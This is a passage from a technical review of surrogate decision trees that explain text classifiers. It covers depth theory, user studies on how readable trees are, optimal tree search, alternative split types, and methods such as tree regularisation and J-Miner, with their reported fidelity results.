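A developer might expect the required depth to rise gradually with the fidelity demanded, perhaps quickly for some classifiers and slowly for others. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, proved that a guarantee covering every possible distribution of inputs cannot behave this way. For a two-label classifier and a sufficiently simple family of tests, which includes thresholds on single features, there are only three possibilities:

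1. On some distributions, no tree built from those tests comes arbitrarily close to the classifier, however deep it is.
2. Trees can come as close as desired on any distribution, but no formula based on the desired fidelity alone limits the depth they need.
3. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every fidelity below 100%.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate these three cases with a classifier that labels points inside a disk positive. Tests on the horizontal coordinate alone can't reproduce the disk, because they give the same result for a point inside it and a point directly above it. Tests that use straight lines in any direction can approximate the disk with a polygon, but the number of sides needed grows without limit as the data crowds closer to the edge. If no data falls in a narrow ring around the disk, a single polygon with its sides inside the ring works for every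 such distribution.

The third possibility is surprising because the same depth is enough for both 90% and 99.9% fidelity. The proof starts from trees of a fixed depth that beat chance by a fixed amount on every distribution. A majority vote among a fixed number of these trees classifies every point in a finite sample correctly. A single tree can compute this vote if a copy of the second tree replaces each leaf of the first, a copy of the third replaces each leaf of the result, and so on. The combined tree may be very deep, but its depth doesn't grow with the fidelity required.

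A slanted boundary belongs to the second group when the tree splits on thresholds of single features. A fine enough staircase of these splits can approximate the boundary on any distribution, but no fixed depth is enough for all the groups of four points from Moshkovitz and colleagues. With a margin $\gamma$, the same boundary belongs to the third group, because some single split then always beats chance by at least $\gamma/2$.

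Bressan and colleagues also give an explicit depth for turning a small advantage into high fidelity. Combined with the margin theorem, it becomes

$$\text{depth} \le \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$$

For a fidelity of 95%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, and the formula gives these values:

| Margin | Guaranteed fidelity of the best single split | Depth that guarantees 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 85% | 9 |
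| 0.5 | 75% | 18 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 51 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 460 |

Even a very wide margin of 0.7 doesn't guarantee 95% fidelity from a tree that fits on a page. However, these depths cover the worst possible distribution, and a website has only one distribution. On the evenly filled square, which has no margin, four levels are enough for 96.9% fidelity. Bressan and colleagues also prove only that a suitable tree exists. They leave open how much data or computing time it takes to find one, and a greedy algorithm may miss it.

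A developer therefore cannot determine from theory alone whether three levels will be enough for a given classifier, but a quick measurement gives a good indication. For each feature, the developer finds the threshold that best matches the classifier's labels and checks its fidelity on held-out documents. If the best feature reaches 90% on a task with two equally common labels, that feature carries most of the evidence and a shallow tree should work. If no feature gets much above 55%, the evidence is probably spread across many features. A linear surrogate fitted to the same features can confirm this. If its fidelity is high, the features contain the information, but the shallow tree cannot use it because each split tests only one feature.

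## How large a tree people can read

Surrogate trees are kept shallow so that people can read them. Cao and colleagues limit the depth of the trees they draw to make the decision pattern clear. Breslow and Aha (1997) had already noted in *Simplifying decision trees* that, for many practical tasks, tree-growing algorithms produce trees too large and complex for users to comprehend. Nobody would read the 702-leaf tree that PEACH grew for IMDB, but only experiments with people can show at what size, between a three-level tree and that one, reading becomes difficult.

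### Measures of reading effort

Depth is one measure of the effort of reading a tree. Others are the number of leaves, the average number of tests a document goes through, and the number of distinct tests on a path. These measures can rank the same trees differently. For example, in a chain, every split sends some documents straight to a leaf and the rest on to the next split. A chain can be deeper than a balanced tree and still put documents through fewer tests on average.

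| | Balanced tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 8 | 8 |
| Splits | 7 | 7 |
| Depth | 3 | 7 |
| Average tests per document if all leaves are equally full | 3 | 4.4 |
| Average tests per document if each split in the chain sends half its documents to a leaf | 3 | 2.0 |

The chain is more than twice as deep, but a typical document may still reach its leaf sooner.

The number of tests on a path can also overstate the length of its rule because, as Bastani and colleagues point out, some tests make others redundant. If a path requires feature 12 to exceed 0.1 and later requires it to exceed 0.3, the first condition adds nothing. At most one lower and one upper bound matter for each feature, so ten tests on three features reduce to three ranges. This shortens the path when it is written as a rule, but someone reading the drawn tree still has to follow all ten tests. Di Castro and Bertini (2019),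 in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, add that when a feature recurs at several levels, it is hard to see how the tree uses it overall.

The measure that matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A moderator who asks why one comment was labeled "toxic" needs to read only the path that comment took through the tree (a local reading). An auditor looking for faults anywhere in the classifier has to read every path (a global reading). In a full three-level PEACH tree with 100 words at each split, a local reading covers 300 words and a global reading covers 700.

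A depth limit keeps every path short but only loosely limits the tree's total size. A four-level tree can have anywhere from five to 16 leaves. Di Castro and Bertini grew surrogate trees for three classifiers on a credit-risk dataset. With six levels, the trees had 101 to 113 nodes, close to the maximum of 127, and matched the classifiers on 94.0% to 95.4% of samples. Perfect fidelity took 12 to 14 levels and 271 to 353 nodes. They probably measured fidelity on the samples used to grow the trees, so it would be lower on new ones. Most people could follow a path of six tests, but reading a whole six-level tree would require following more than 50 paths.

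### Where the usual limits come from

Common depth limits range from two to four levels, and their proponents give little evidence for them. The R documentation for iml, a set of tools for explaining models, cites no study for its two-level default. Cao and colleagues limited their film-review trees to three levels for performance and interpretability, but did not explain why they chose three rather than four.

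Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, call four levels a reasonable threshold for interpretability and mention that such a tree fits on an A4 page. They also limited the depth because they trained a further model on the data in each leaf, and a deeper tree would have left too little data for this.

They also cite Feldman (2000) for the finding that people can understand logical rules with a complexity of up to five to nine, depending on their ability. Complexity here means the length of the shortest equivalent formula, usually counted in yes-or-no conditions. A path's complexity is at most its number of tests, so this range would allow paths of up to nine tests.

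A whole tree is much more complex than one of its paths. Suppose a full tree with two labels tests a different yes-or-no feature at every split, and each split on the last level separates positive from negative. The formula for "positive" must mention every split above the last level twice, once for each answer, and every split on the last level once. For depth $d$, its length is

$$L(d) = 2\left(2^{d-1}-1\right) + 2^{d-1} = 3\cdot 2^{d-1} - 2$$

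This gives 4 conditions at depth two, 10 at depth three and 22 at depth four. Feldman's range would therefore allow up to nine levels for a local reading, but only two if the reader has to understand a full tree as a single rule. The range doesn't particularly support a limit of four.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist George Miller's argument that working memory holds about seven items. But an item can be a group of smaller ones. The letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, so the limit doesn't translate directly into a number of levels or leaves. A printed tree also stays in view, so the reader doesn't have to memorise it.

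### Experiments that varied the size

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested tree reading directly in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*. Their 69 respondents were data-mining experts, students and other IT specialists, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and 2 to 7 levels, and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds using features such as feathers and number of legs.

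In one task, respondents used a tree to classify an animal. The depth of the leaf they had to reach slowed them down most. A deeper leaf significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16 of 18, but had no effect on accuracy, which was 97.6% across the task. Accuracy was lower when respondents had to work out which features would need to change to put an animal in a different class (87.7%), or find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that cannot fly (72.8%).

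Respondents also rated how difficult 11 whole trees were to understand. The average rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and only 0.57 with depth. In a direct comparison, over 90% found a tree with four leaves easier than one with ten. When they compared two nine-leaf trees, one with two levels and the other with four, 35% saw no difference. Only 29% saw more than a slight difference, and they were about evenly split over which tree was better.

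The number of leaves therefore seems to determine how hard a small tree is to read as a whole, while path length determines how long it takes to classify one case. Overall depth is a poor substitute for either. Two years earlier, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) had criticised measures based only on model complexity, including the number of leaves. Leaf count did better in the later survey than this criticism suggests, but the survey included no tree with more than 11 leaves.

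Names mattered almost as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a tree with meaningful feature and class names to one with random names by an average of 1.54. Their preference for four leaves over ten averaged 1.92. A PEACH tree's features have no names, so it could be harder to read than an animal tree of the same size, depending on how well the word clouds replace the names.

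Lage and colleagues' results also suggest that unfamiliar features slow readers down. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed practice questions and didn't take too long. Participants used sets of if-then rules to answer questions about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Each extra rule added about one second to the response time, and each newly defined concept added about six. Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out, although naming made the rules shorter.

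None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and used practice questions to screen out people who struggled with the task. The results are therefore better evidence about effort than about when people start to make mistakes. They also come from rule sets rather than trees. Still, a word cloud resembles a new concept, since the reader has to work out what its words have in common. If working that out takes similar effort, the number of different clouds may matter more than the number of levels in the tree.

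### Deeper surrogates and higher trust

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, varied the depth of a surrogate tree, and their result seems to contradict the case for small trees. They told 57 psychology undergraduates at Cardiff University that an AI could predict a wine's region almost perfectly from seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity. The students had to learn to do the same. One group had no tree, and the others had a tree with one, two or three levels. Everyone practised on 60 wines with feedback and then classified 60 without it.

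Students with a tree were much more accurate than those without one, but the depth of the tree made little difference. Decisions took about three times as long with three levels as with one. Students with deeper trees nevertheless rated their understanding of the AI and their trust in it more highly. Students whose trees had only one or two levels generally trusted the AI less than those with no tree.

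Fidelity varied with depth, so the students may have rated deeper trees higher because they matched the AI better rather than because they were larger. The deeper trees were meant to approximate the AI more closely, and feedback during practice could expose a shallow tree's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that people who spent more time on a deep tree may have felt that the system deserved their trust. They expect very deep trees to become a burden, but they tested nothing beyond three levels and had only about 14 students per group.

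Students with three levels also rated their understanding of the AI higher, but they were no better at the task. This matters for an audit, where greater trust is useful only if it is warranted. Lage and colleagues cite Bussone and colleagues' (2015) study of clinical decision support, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance.

### Larger explanations that people read well

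Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about a diabetes-risk model, using both a 31-node tree and a shorter list of rules. A binary tree of that size has 16 leaves and at least four levels of splits. The students answered at least as accurately with the tree as with the rules, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

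The rule list was shorter than the tree but harder to use, because a rule applies only if none of the earlier rules does, so the reader has to keep track of all of them. When students had to work out which rules were relevant to patients taking arthritis medication, 65% succeeded, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree. In a second comparison, on a controller that balances a pole on a cart, a 15-node tree did about as well as a smaller set of independent rules. Bastani and colleagues did not compare trees of different sizes for the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder a 31-node tree is to use than a smaller one.

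The larger tree showed a pattern that a very small one would have missed. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it labelled those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and may have received advice that lowered their risk. The pattern applied only to this subgroup, so the tree had to split on age and cholesterol first, and a two-level limit would have left no third level to show it.

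Other studies disagree about the best format. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) measured business students' accuracy, speed and confidence when using tables, trees and rules for a credit-scoring task. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favoured tables. In Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), 50 students compared pairs of models and found trees easier to understand than rules. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) reviews another experiment, in which structured text did better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions for a given action. The best format seems to depend on the task, so leaf counts are most useful for comparing explanations of the same kind.

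Layout can also make a large explanation more manageable. Yuan and colleagues draw a tree of rules with all tests on the same feature in one column, and 24 volunteers used it with very high accuracy. They cite an earlier controlled study in which this kind of alignment made people much faster but hardly changed their accuracy. Di Castro and Bertini's tool lets users collapse branches and see the rules in a table. They tried it with five people experienced in machine learning, two of whom spent almost an hour on the credit-risk data and drew many conclusions from it. This is encouraging for specialists, but few content moderators would have an hour for it.

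Piltaver and colleagues also found that experience mattered. When respondents looked for unusual animals, the data-mining experts gave the right answer 89% of the time and the students 64%. A tree that suits the engineers who built a classifier may therefore be too difficult for the people who have to act on the classifier's labels.

The evidence on completeness is also mixed. Lage and colleagues cite Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who found that complete explanations were important for understanding accurately how a recommendation system worked, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017), who found that people were worse at predicting a house-price model's output when the explanation was longer. Both results are plausible for surrogate trees, because a small tree is easier to follow but a reader can't learn from it about a group of documents it leaves out.

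### How people judged PEACH

Cao and colleagues asked 26 judges to compare PEACH's explanations with those from LIME and anchors. The judges assessed 75 samples from four datasets and chose the method they trusted more or called it a tie.

| Dataset | Chose PEACH over LIME | Chose LIME | Chose PEACH over anchors | Chose anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 92.3% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 2.1% |
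| SST2 (film reviews) | 88.4% | 1.8% | 87.2% | 2.5% |
| TREC (question types) | 96.1% | 1.2% | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| BBCNews (news topics) | 84.6% | 3.9% | 85.3% | 3.5% |

Several judges said they liked seeing the full decision process and being able to check the context at each node. The preference is too strong to be chance and held for both short questions and long news articles.

The judges also agreed closely with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, was between 0.71 and 0.85. In the LIME comparison on MR, nearly everyone chose PEACH, so two judges would have agreed about 86% of the time by chance. The kappa of 0.83 means they agreed about 98% of the time, so the few votes for LIME or a tie must have fallen mostly on the same samples. Those samples might be cases where PEACH's display works badly, but Cao and colleagues do not discuss them.

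The judges said which explanation they trusted but were not asked to predict the label of a new document, so the evaluation does not show that they understood the classifier. Trust is weak evidence of understanding, because people in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment trusted a biased classifier after seeing a misleading surrogate. All 26 judges studied computer science and were probably more used to tree diagrams than most moderators or journalists.

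The choice of samples also favoured PEACH. Cao and colleagues included only documents for which PEACH and the competing method gave the same prediction. LIME and anchors normally explain the source classifier's own prediction, so this rule probably removed the documents on which the tree and the classifier disagreed. If so, the judges never saw the tree explain a label that the classifier did not give.

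Cao and colleagues did not vary tree depth either, so their results can't show whether the judges would have liked a five-level tree just as much. They also can't show whether the judges preferred the tree itself or the word clouds.

### When extra levels help the reader

The BBC News tree shows that a depth limit can reduce fidelity without making a tree much easier to read. The five-level version has seven leaves, which is within the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested. Judging by leaf count, reading the whole tree should be about as easy as reading many of the trees that a three-level limit would allow. But its fidelity to BERT is at least 94.4%, compared with at most 83.7% for the three-level version.

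The longer paths do give the reader more chances to go wrong. Suppose someone uses the tree to predict BERT's labels and takes the right branch at each split with probability $q$. Assume that every article passes through the maximum number of splits, that a wrong turn always leads to a wrong label, and that the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the tree's. The five-level tree is then the better guide if

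$$0.944\,q^5 > 0.837\,q^3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \sqrt{0.837/0.944} \approx 0.94$$

These assumptions are unfavorable to the deeper tree, since some of its paths have fewer than five tests. With named features, most readers should pass this threshold easily. Piltaver and colleagues' respondents classified 97.6% of animals correctly, even though each classification could involve several tests.

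Word clouds make the threshold harder to reach, because the reader has to guess which branch a new article takes. A reader who guesses right 90% of the time at each test would follow 59% of five-test paths correctly, compared with 73% of three-test paths. The three-level tree could then be the better guide, even though it matches BERT less often.

A simple experiment could measure $q$. Participants would see the word clouds on the two sides of a split, read a new article and say which side the article belongs on. They would then predict BERT's label using trees with different numbers of levels and leaves. Including articles on which the tree and BERT disagree would also show how often people who read the tree correctly still predict BERT's label wrongly.

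## Getting more fidelity from a small explanation

People can read a tree with about ten leaves, judging by the trees that Piltaver and colleagues tested, so there is little room to raise fidelity by adding splits. A developer can instead search harder for the best tree of a given size, let each split use more information, train the classifier so that a small tree can match it, or look for better features or another form of rule. Only some of these methods have published fidelity scores for text classifiers.

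| Method | What it changes | Main published measure | Tested on text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal trees | the search for splits | accuracy | no |
| m-of-n splits | the test at each node | fidelity | no |
| Tree regularisation | the classifier's training | accuracy and fidelity | no |
| J-Miner | the features and the form of rule | fidelity | yes |
| Evolved formulas | the form of rule | F1 score on gold labels | yes |
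| Sentence prototypes | the features and the form of rule | fidelity | yes |
| Language-model questions | the classifier itself | accuracy | yes |

### Searching for the best tree of a given depth

Greedy growth often misses the best tree of a given depth. On the square with a diagonal boundary, CART's three-level tree had an error of 8.6%, while the best one had 6.25%. An optimal tree algorithm searches all trees within a depth limit for the one with the fewest errors on the training documents. If the training labels are the source classifier's predictions, every error is a disagreement with the classifier, so the search directly maximises fidelity on those documents. Greedy growth instead chooses splits by entropy or Gini impurity, which are only proxies for fidelity.

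Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, present ConTree, which finds such trees for numerical features. Let $E(S,d)$ be the smallest possible number of errors on a set of documents $S$ with $d$ levels left. With no levels left, the node is a leaf, and $E$ counts the documents that don't have its most common label. Otherwise,

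$$E(S,d) = \min_{f,\tau}\left[E(S_{f\le\tau},\,d-1) + E(S_{f>\tau},\,d-1)\right]$$

where $f$ is a feature and $\tau$ a threshold.

Trying every tree would take far too long, because each extra level can multiply the work by the number of candidate tests, about 87,000 for the BBC news articles. ConTree skips most of these tests by comparing neighbouring thresholds. Suppose the best tree so far makes 120 errors, and the best tree with a threshold of 0.3 on feature 12 makes 140. Moving the threshold past one document can remove at most one error, so any threshold within 20 documents of 0.3 gives at least 120 errors, and ConTree can ignore it.

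With a depth limit of three, ConTree's test accuracy was on average 4.7 points higher than CART's across 16 tabular datasets. Most of the gain came from the four datasets with seven or more labels, where it averaged 14.5 points, compared with 1.4 points on the other twelve.

The largest gain was on a dataset of image segments with seven equally common labels, where accuracy rose from 56.8% with CART to 87.1% with ConTree. CART's trees probably left out three labels, because a tree that assigns only four can score at most 57.1%. ConTree's trees must have included all seven in at least some of the five runs, because a tree that assigns six can score at most 85.7%. The three-level BBC tree also seems to have left out a topic, so an optimal search might well recover it. On a dataset of steel faults with 1,552 training examples and 27 features, the three-level search took 55 seconds. BBC News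 has fewer documents but 71 features, so the search should take longer but is probably still feasible.

A developer can have the source classifier label any number of documents, but more training data does not make up for greedy search. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) compared greedy and optimal trees on 109 real datasets in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, the largest comparison so far, and found that the gap between them grew with the amount of data. At a fixed depth, the greedy trees failed to recover the optimal ones even with more examples. Without a depth limit, the greedy trees became as accurate as the optimal ones or more accurate, but remained larger.

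The search does have to get far enough. ConTree needed at most 136 seconds for three levels on any of the 16 datasets, but on four of them it had not finished a four-level search after four hours. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, explain why stopping it early is risky. ConTree perfects the left side of the tree before it turns to the right, so an interrupted search can leave a lopsided tree. Their own algorithm, CA-ConTree, starts from the greedy choices and gradually allows more departures from them. With a limit of ten minutes, the average test accuracies on the same datasets were:

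| Algorithm | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| C4.5 (greedy) | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| ConTree | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| CA-ConTree | 90.3% | 91.0% |

*Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundation* (He, 2025) expresses doubt that every algorithm described as optimal is optimal. ConTree and its predecessor Quant-BnB returned trees with very different error counts on the same datasets, and the paper suggests that Quant-BnB may not search all possible trees. This matters less for a surrogate than it would elsewhere, because a developer can measure the finished tree's fidelity on held-out documents regardless of how the algorithm found it.

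An optimal tree is no harder to read than an ordinary tree of the same depth, because it uses the same kind of splits. It is therefore the easiest change to recommend, even though all these results are accuracies on tabular data. The algorithms would run unchanged on embedding features and predicted labels.

### Splits that use several features

TREPAN's splits are often m-of-n tests, which a document passes if at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold. For example, a film review might pass if at least two of these three conditions hold: it contains "dull", it contains "slow", and it doesn't contain "funny". TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, sometimes raising $m$ as well, for as long as the split improves.

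Ordinary trees need many splits to represent a rule that counts features, because they need a separate branch for each sequence of answers. "At least two of three" takes five splits on three levels, and "at least five of nine" takes 251 splits on nine levels. In the earlier example with 100 independent features of equal weight, no ordinary three-level tree could match the classifier on more than 55.5% of documents. A single split that tests whether at least five of nine features are above zero would match it on about 58%.

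PEACH's averaged features already provide much of this benefit. In the earlier example of eleven coordinates that carry the same signal, a split on their average is right for more than 99.9% of reviews. A split that requires at least six of the eleven to be above zero is right for 99.6%, slightly less often because it ignores how far each coordinate is from zero.

A list of unrelated conditions is hard to understand. Concept Tree, Renard and colleagues' surrogate method, therefore builds each split from features that belong to one concept, such as a family of related economic indicators. Experts can define the concepts, or an algorithm can find them from correlations. Renard and colleagues report that this made trees easier to interpret while preserving fidelity, so the main benefit was interpretability rather than fidelity. With embeddings, groups found by correlation would have no names.

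#### Slanted splits

A slanted split tests a weighted sum of features. A linear head with two labels does the same, so one such split can match it perfectly. For five news topics, a tree can reproduce the head in four levels by comparing the scores for business and technology, then comparing the higher one with politics, and so on. Neither tree explains much, because every test has 768 weights and the tree repeats the head's calculation.

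Using fewer features makes the sum easier to read but lowers fidelity again. With 100 independent features, a slanted split on ten of them matches the classifier on 60.2% of documents. An ordinary tree with ten levels can do no better than that, so replacing depth with longer tests gains little when the evidence is spread across many features.

Slanted splits are also hard to find. He notes that even growing a tree greedily is NP-hard with them, because $N$ documents with $D$ features allow on the order of $N^D$ different splits, or roughly $10^{219}$ for the BBC articles. A surrogate could avoid most of this search by starting from the head's weights and removing the smallest.

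#### Soft splits

A soft split sends a document down both branches, with more weight on one side the further the document is from the threshold. One common formula for the weight of the upper branch is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\tau)/s}}$$

where $s$ controls how gradual the change is. The tree's output is the weighted average of the values at its leaves.

Soft splits can reproduce the diagonal boundary exactly. Let a two-level tree split on $x_1$ at the root and on $x_2$ in both branches, with every threshold at 0.5 and the same $s$. Its leaves have the value 1 if both features are high, 0 if both are low and ½ otherwise. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the weights of the "high" branches, the output is

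$$p_1p_2 + \tfrac12 p_1(1-p_2) + \tfrac12(1-p_1)p_2 = \tfrac12(p_1+p_2)$$

This is above ½ exactly when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, so fidelity is 100%, compared with at most 87.5% for a two-level tree with hard splits. But the reader no longer has a single path to follow, because every document reaches all four leaves, or all 32 in a full five-level tree, with weights that few people could work out by eye.

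Another option is to keep hard splits and make the leaves more informative. SLIM fits a small additive model in each leaf instead of a constant. Among the methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues compared, it had the strongest overall results for forests that predict numbers. A developer could fit SLIM to a text classifier's log-odds, but if the classifier's head is linear and the features are the full embedding, one additive model would match those log-odds without a tree.

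### Training a classifier that suits a small tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sparsity*, changed the classifier instead of the surrogate. Their method, tree regularisation, penalises a neural network during training if imitating it takes a tree with long paths. Training minimises

$$L(W) + \lambda\,\Omega(W), \qquad \Omega(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{path}(T_W, x_i)$$

Here $L(W)$ is the usual prediction loss for weights $W$, and $T_W$ is a tree fitted to the network's current predictions. The second term is the average number of nodes a training example passes through in that tree, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to risk for shorter paths.

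Ordinary training can't use this penalty directly, because a tiny change in the weights either leaves the tree unchanged or alters it abruptly, so there is no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights, and used the estimate's gradient to train the first. This is practical when the first network is small, but BERT-base is far larger, so a developer would probably have to apply the penalty to a small part of the model, such as the head and an added layer that condenses the embedding.

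The penalty also doesn't control depth, since a tree with a deep chain of splits can have a short average path. Tree regularisation may therefore be better suited to a moderator who reads one document's path than to an auditor who needs to read the whole tree.

One small tree may be too restrictive when different groups of inputs follow different rules. A regional version of the method divides the inputs into regions and encourages a simple tree in each. Its reported average fidelity is 89%, but the reader has several trees to study. The experiments with both versions used medical records and other data but did not include text classifiers.

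Tree regularisation makes most sense before deployment. An organisation that already uses a classifier would have to retrain it, and the tree would then describe the new classifier, which may have different faults.

### Internal signals with names

J-Miner, a method from Gao and colleagues, replaces unnamed embedding coordinates with signals named after words. The main source classifiers in their tests were versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small generative language model, each fine-tuned to output a label for one task.

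To predict the next token, a language model converts its last internal vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. J-Miner applies a similar conversion to vectors from earlier layers. For the vector $h_{\ell,p}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, the scores are

$$r_{\ell,p} = U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell\, h_{\ell,p})$$

where $U$ is the model's output matrix and Norm is its final normalisation step. The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how changes at layer $\ell$ carry through to the last layer, on average over a collection of Wikipedia passages.

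J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring tokens at each position. The variable "bad" is 1 for a text if "bad" is among the top three at any position in the text and any of the layers examined, and 0 otherwise. The method excludes label words such as "positive", which would give the answer away. It ranks the remaining variables by

$$\Delta(v) = |\pi_1(v) - \pi_0(v)|$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of texts with the variable active among those the classifier labels positive and negative. Suppose "bad" is active in 20% of the texts labelled positive and 70% of those labelled negative. The gap is 0.5, and the best rule based on this variable alone has a fidelity of $(1+0.5)/2 = 75\%$, averaged over the two labels.

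The top variables go into a scorecard, which adds up the weights of the active variables and predicts positive if the total is above zero. J-Miner can also produce a Boolean rule, which combines up to five conditions with "and" and "or". For comparison, Gao and colleagues fitted scorecards to 16 literal words from the texts. The table gives percent fidelity on held-out texts.

| Task | 1 variable | 16 variables | Boolean rule | 16 literal words |
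|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 95.0 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 92.3 |
| Tweet sentiment | 69.8 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Formality | 83.3 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 78.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 76.0 | 89.5 | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| Toxicity | 77.8 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 61.0 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 66.3 |
| Mean | 76.7 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 71.7 |

The Boolean rules are closest to a shallow tree. They use each variable at most once, so a tree with five levels or fewer can express any of them. Their mean fidelity was less than three points below that of the 16-variable scorecards and 14 points above that of the literal words. A tree built on such variables would have tests that are readable without word clouds.

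Mean fidelity rose from 85.0% with four variables to 88.8% with 16 and 91.3% with 64, so adding variables helped less and less. Since the two labels were about equally common in each task, 88.8% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.78, just under the standard of 0.8 in the study of tabular foundation models.

Results with more than two labels were mixed. The 16-variable scorecards matched 99.3% of the classifier's predictions for three types of voice-assistant request and 86.3% for seven types. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset with three labels, they matched only 66.0%, barely more than the 65.3% matched using literal words. The classifier was right on 62.2% of those texts, so its predictions may not have followed a pattern simple enough for a small rule to capture.

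Gao and colleagues repeated four of the two-label tasks with six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families. The scorecards' fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3% and exceeded that of literal words by at least 11.5 points. Within the Qwen family, mean fidelity fell slightly with size, from 89.9% for the smallest model to 87.7% for one about five times as large.

Their results also offer some evidence that features from an earlier layer can stay faithful to the classifier. On tweet sentiment, IMDB and toxicity, variables from a single layer about 60% of the way up gave fidelities of 83.0%, 87.7% and 89.0%, all within two points of the scores with the full range of layers. At that layer, the label read from the model's output position matched the final label on only 55% to 60% of texts. The vectors for the words apparently contained the evidence for the label before the model had combined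 it into a decision. BERT also learned to predict words during pre-training, so a similar conversion may be possible with BERT, but Gao and colleagues tested only generative models.

### How much the named signals explain

A signal's name is only a rough guide to its meaning. In the six two-label tasks, the text contained the signal's name in only 9.8% of activations. Scorecards refitted without those literal matches had a mean fidelity of 88.6%, almost the same as before, compared with 63.3% for scorecards that used only those matches.

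In the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" was active at the word "soooo", so it may respond to emphasis as well as praise. The scorecard counted it towards positive, but the variables "bad" and "worse" outweighed it. A reader who took the variable names literally would think the classifier had found praise in the tweet.

Readable names also reduce fidelity slightly. When Gao and colleagues left out the correction matrix $J_\ell$, mean fidelity on four tasks rose from 89.9% to 90.8%, but only 24 of the 64 chosen variables had complete English words as names, down from 63. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break internal vectors into separate signals, reached 91.7% but had no names.

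The rules may describe just the task rather than the particular classifier. When Gao and colleagues kept the 16 variables but refitted the weights to the gold labels, mean fidelity barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.7%. On the 281 texts that the classifier got wrong, the refitted scorecards reproduced only seven fewer of its mistakes than the originals did. Learning the weights from the classifier's own labels therefore added almost no fidelity, although those labels had already guided the choice of variables. Much of the fidelity seems to come from patterns that any good classifier for the task would share.

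The word-deletion test provides some evidence that the signals are tied to the classifier's behaviour. For each text, Gao and colleagues took the active variable with the largest contribution to the scorecard and deleted the words where it appeared. The classifier's score moved in the direction the scorecard predicted for 60.9% of texts on average, compared with 48.5% after deleting the same number of random words. The difference was statistically significant on all six tasks.

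In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was active at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words moved the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13 and reversed the label. Deleting "won" and "best" left the label unchanged. But across all tasks, the scorecard's most important variable predicted the wrong direction, or a change that didn't happen, for about four in ten texts.

Gao and colleagues also trained a small text model to predict the 16 variables, so that the scorecard could run without the source classifier. When they trained it only to predict the variables, the scorecard's mean fidelity was 91.1%, higher than with the classifier's actual signals. When the small model also learned from the classifier's label probabilities, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but its predictions of the variables became less accurate, with an average of 4.2 of the 16 wrong. The added training had evidently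 shifted the predicted variables to fit the label, so the scorecard matched the classifier more often but described its internal signals less accurately.

### Formulas, prototypes and questions

*From Embeddings to Equations* uses short formulas instead of a tree. It takes embeddings from a ModernBERT model without fine-tuning it and divides their 768 coordinates into separate groups. For each group, a genetic program creates random arithmetic formulas, keeps those that are short and predict well, and combines or alters them to make the next generation. A label's score is the sum of its formulas across the groups.

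After 30 runs, a selection rule picks the simplest formula set whose validation score is close to the best. The F1 score was about 0.95 on SST-2 film reviews, and 20 newsgroups was the hardest of the five datasets. These scores measure agreement with gold labels rather than fidelity, because there was no fine-tuned classifier to imitate. A formula can represent a slanted or curved boundary more compactly than a staircase of splits, but the reader still has to interpret unnamed coordinates.

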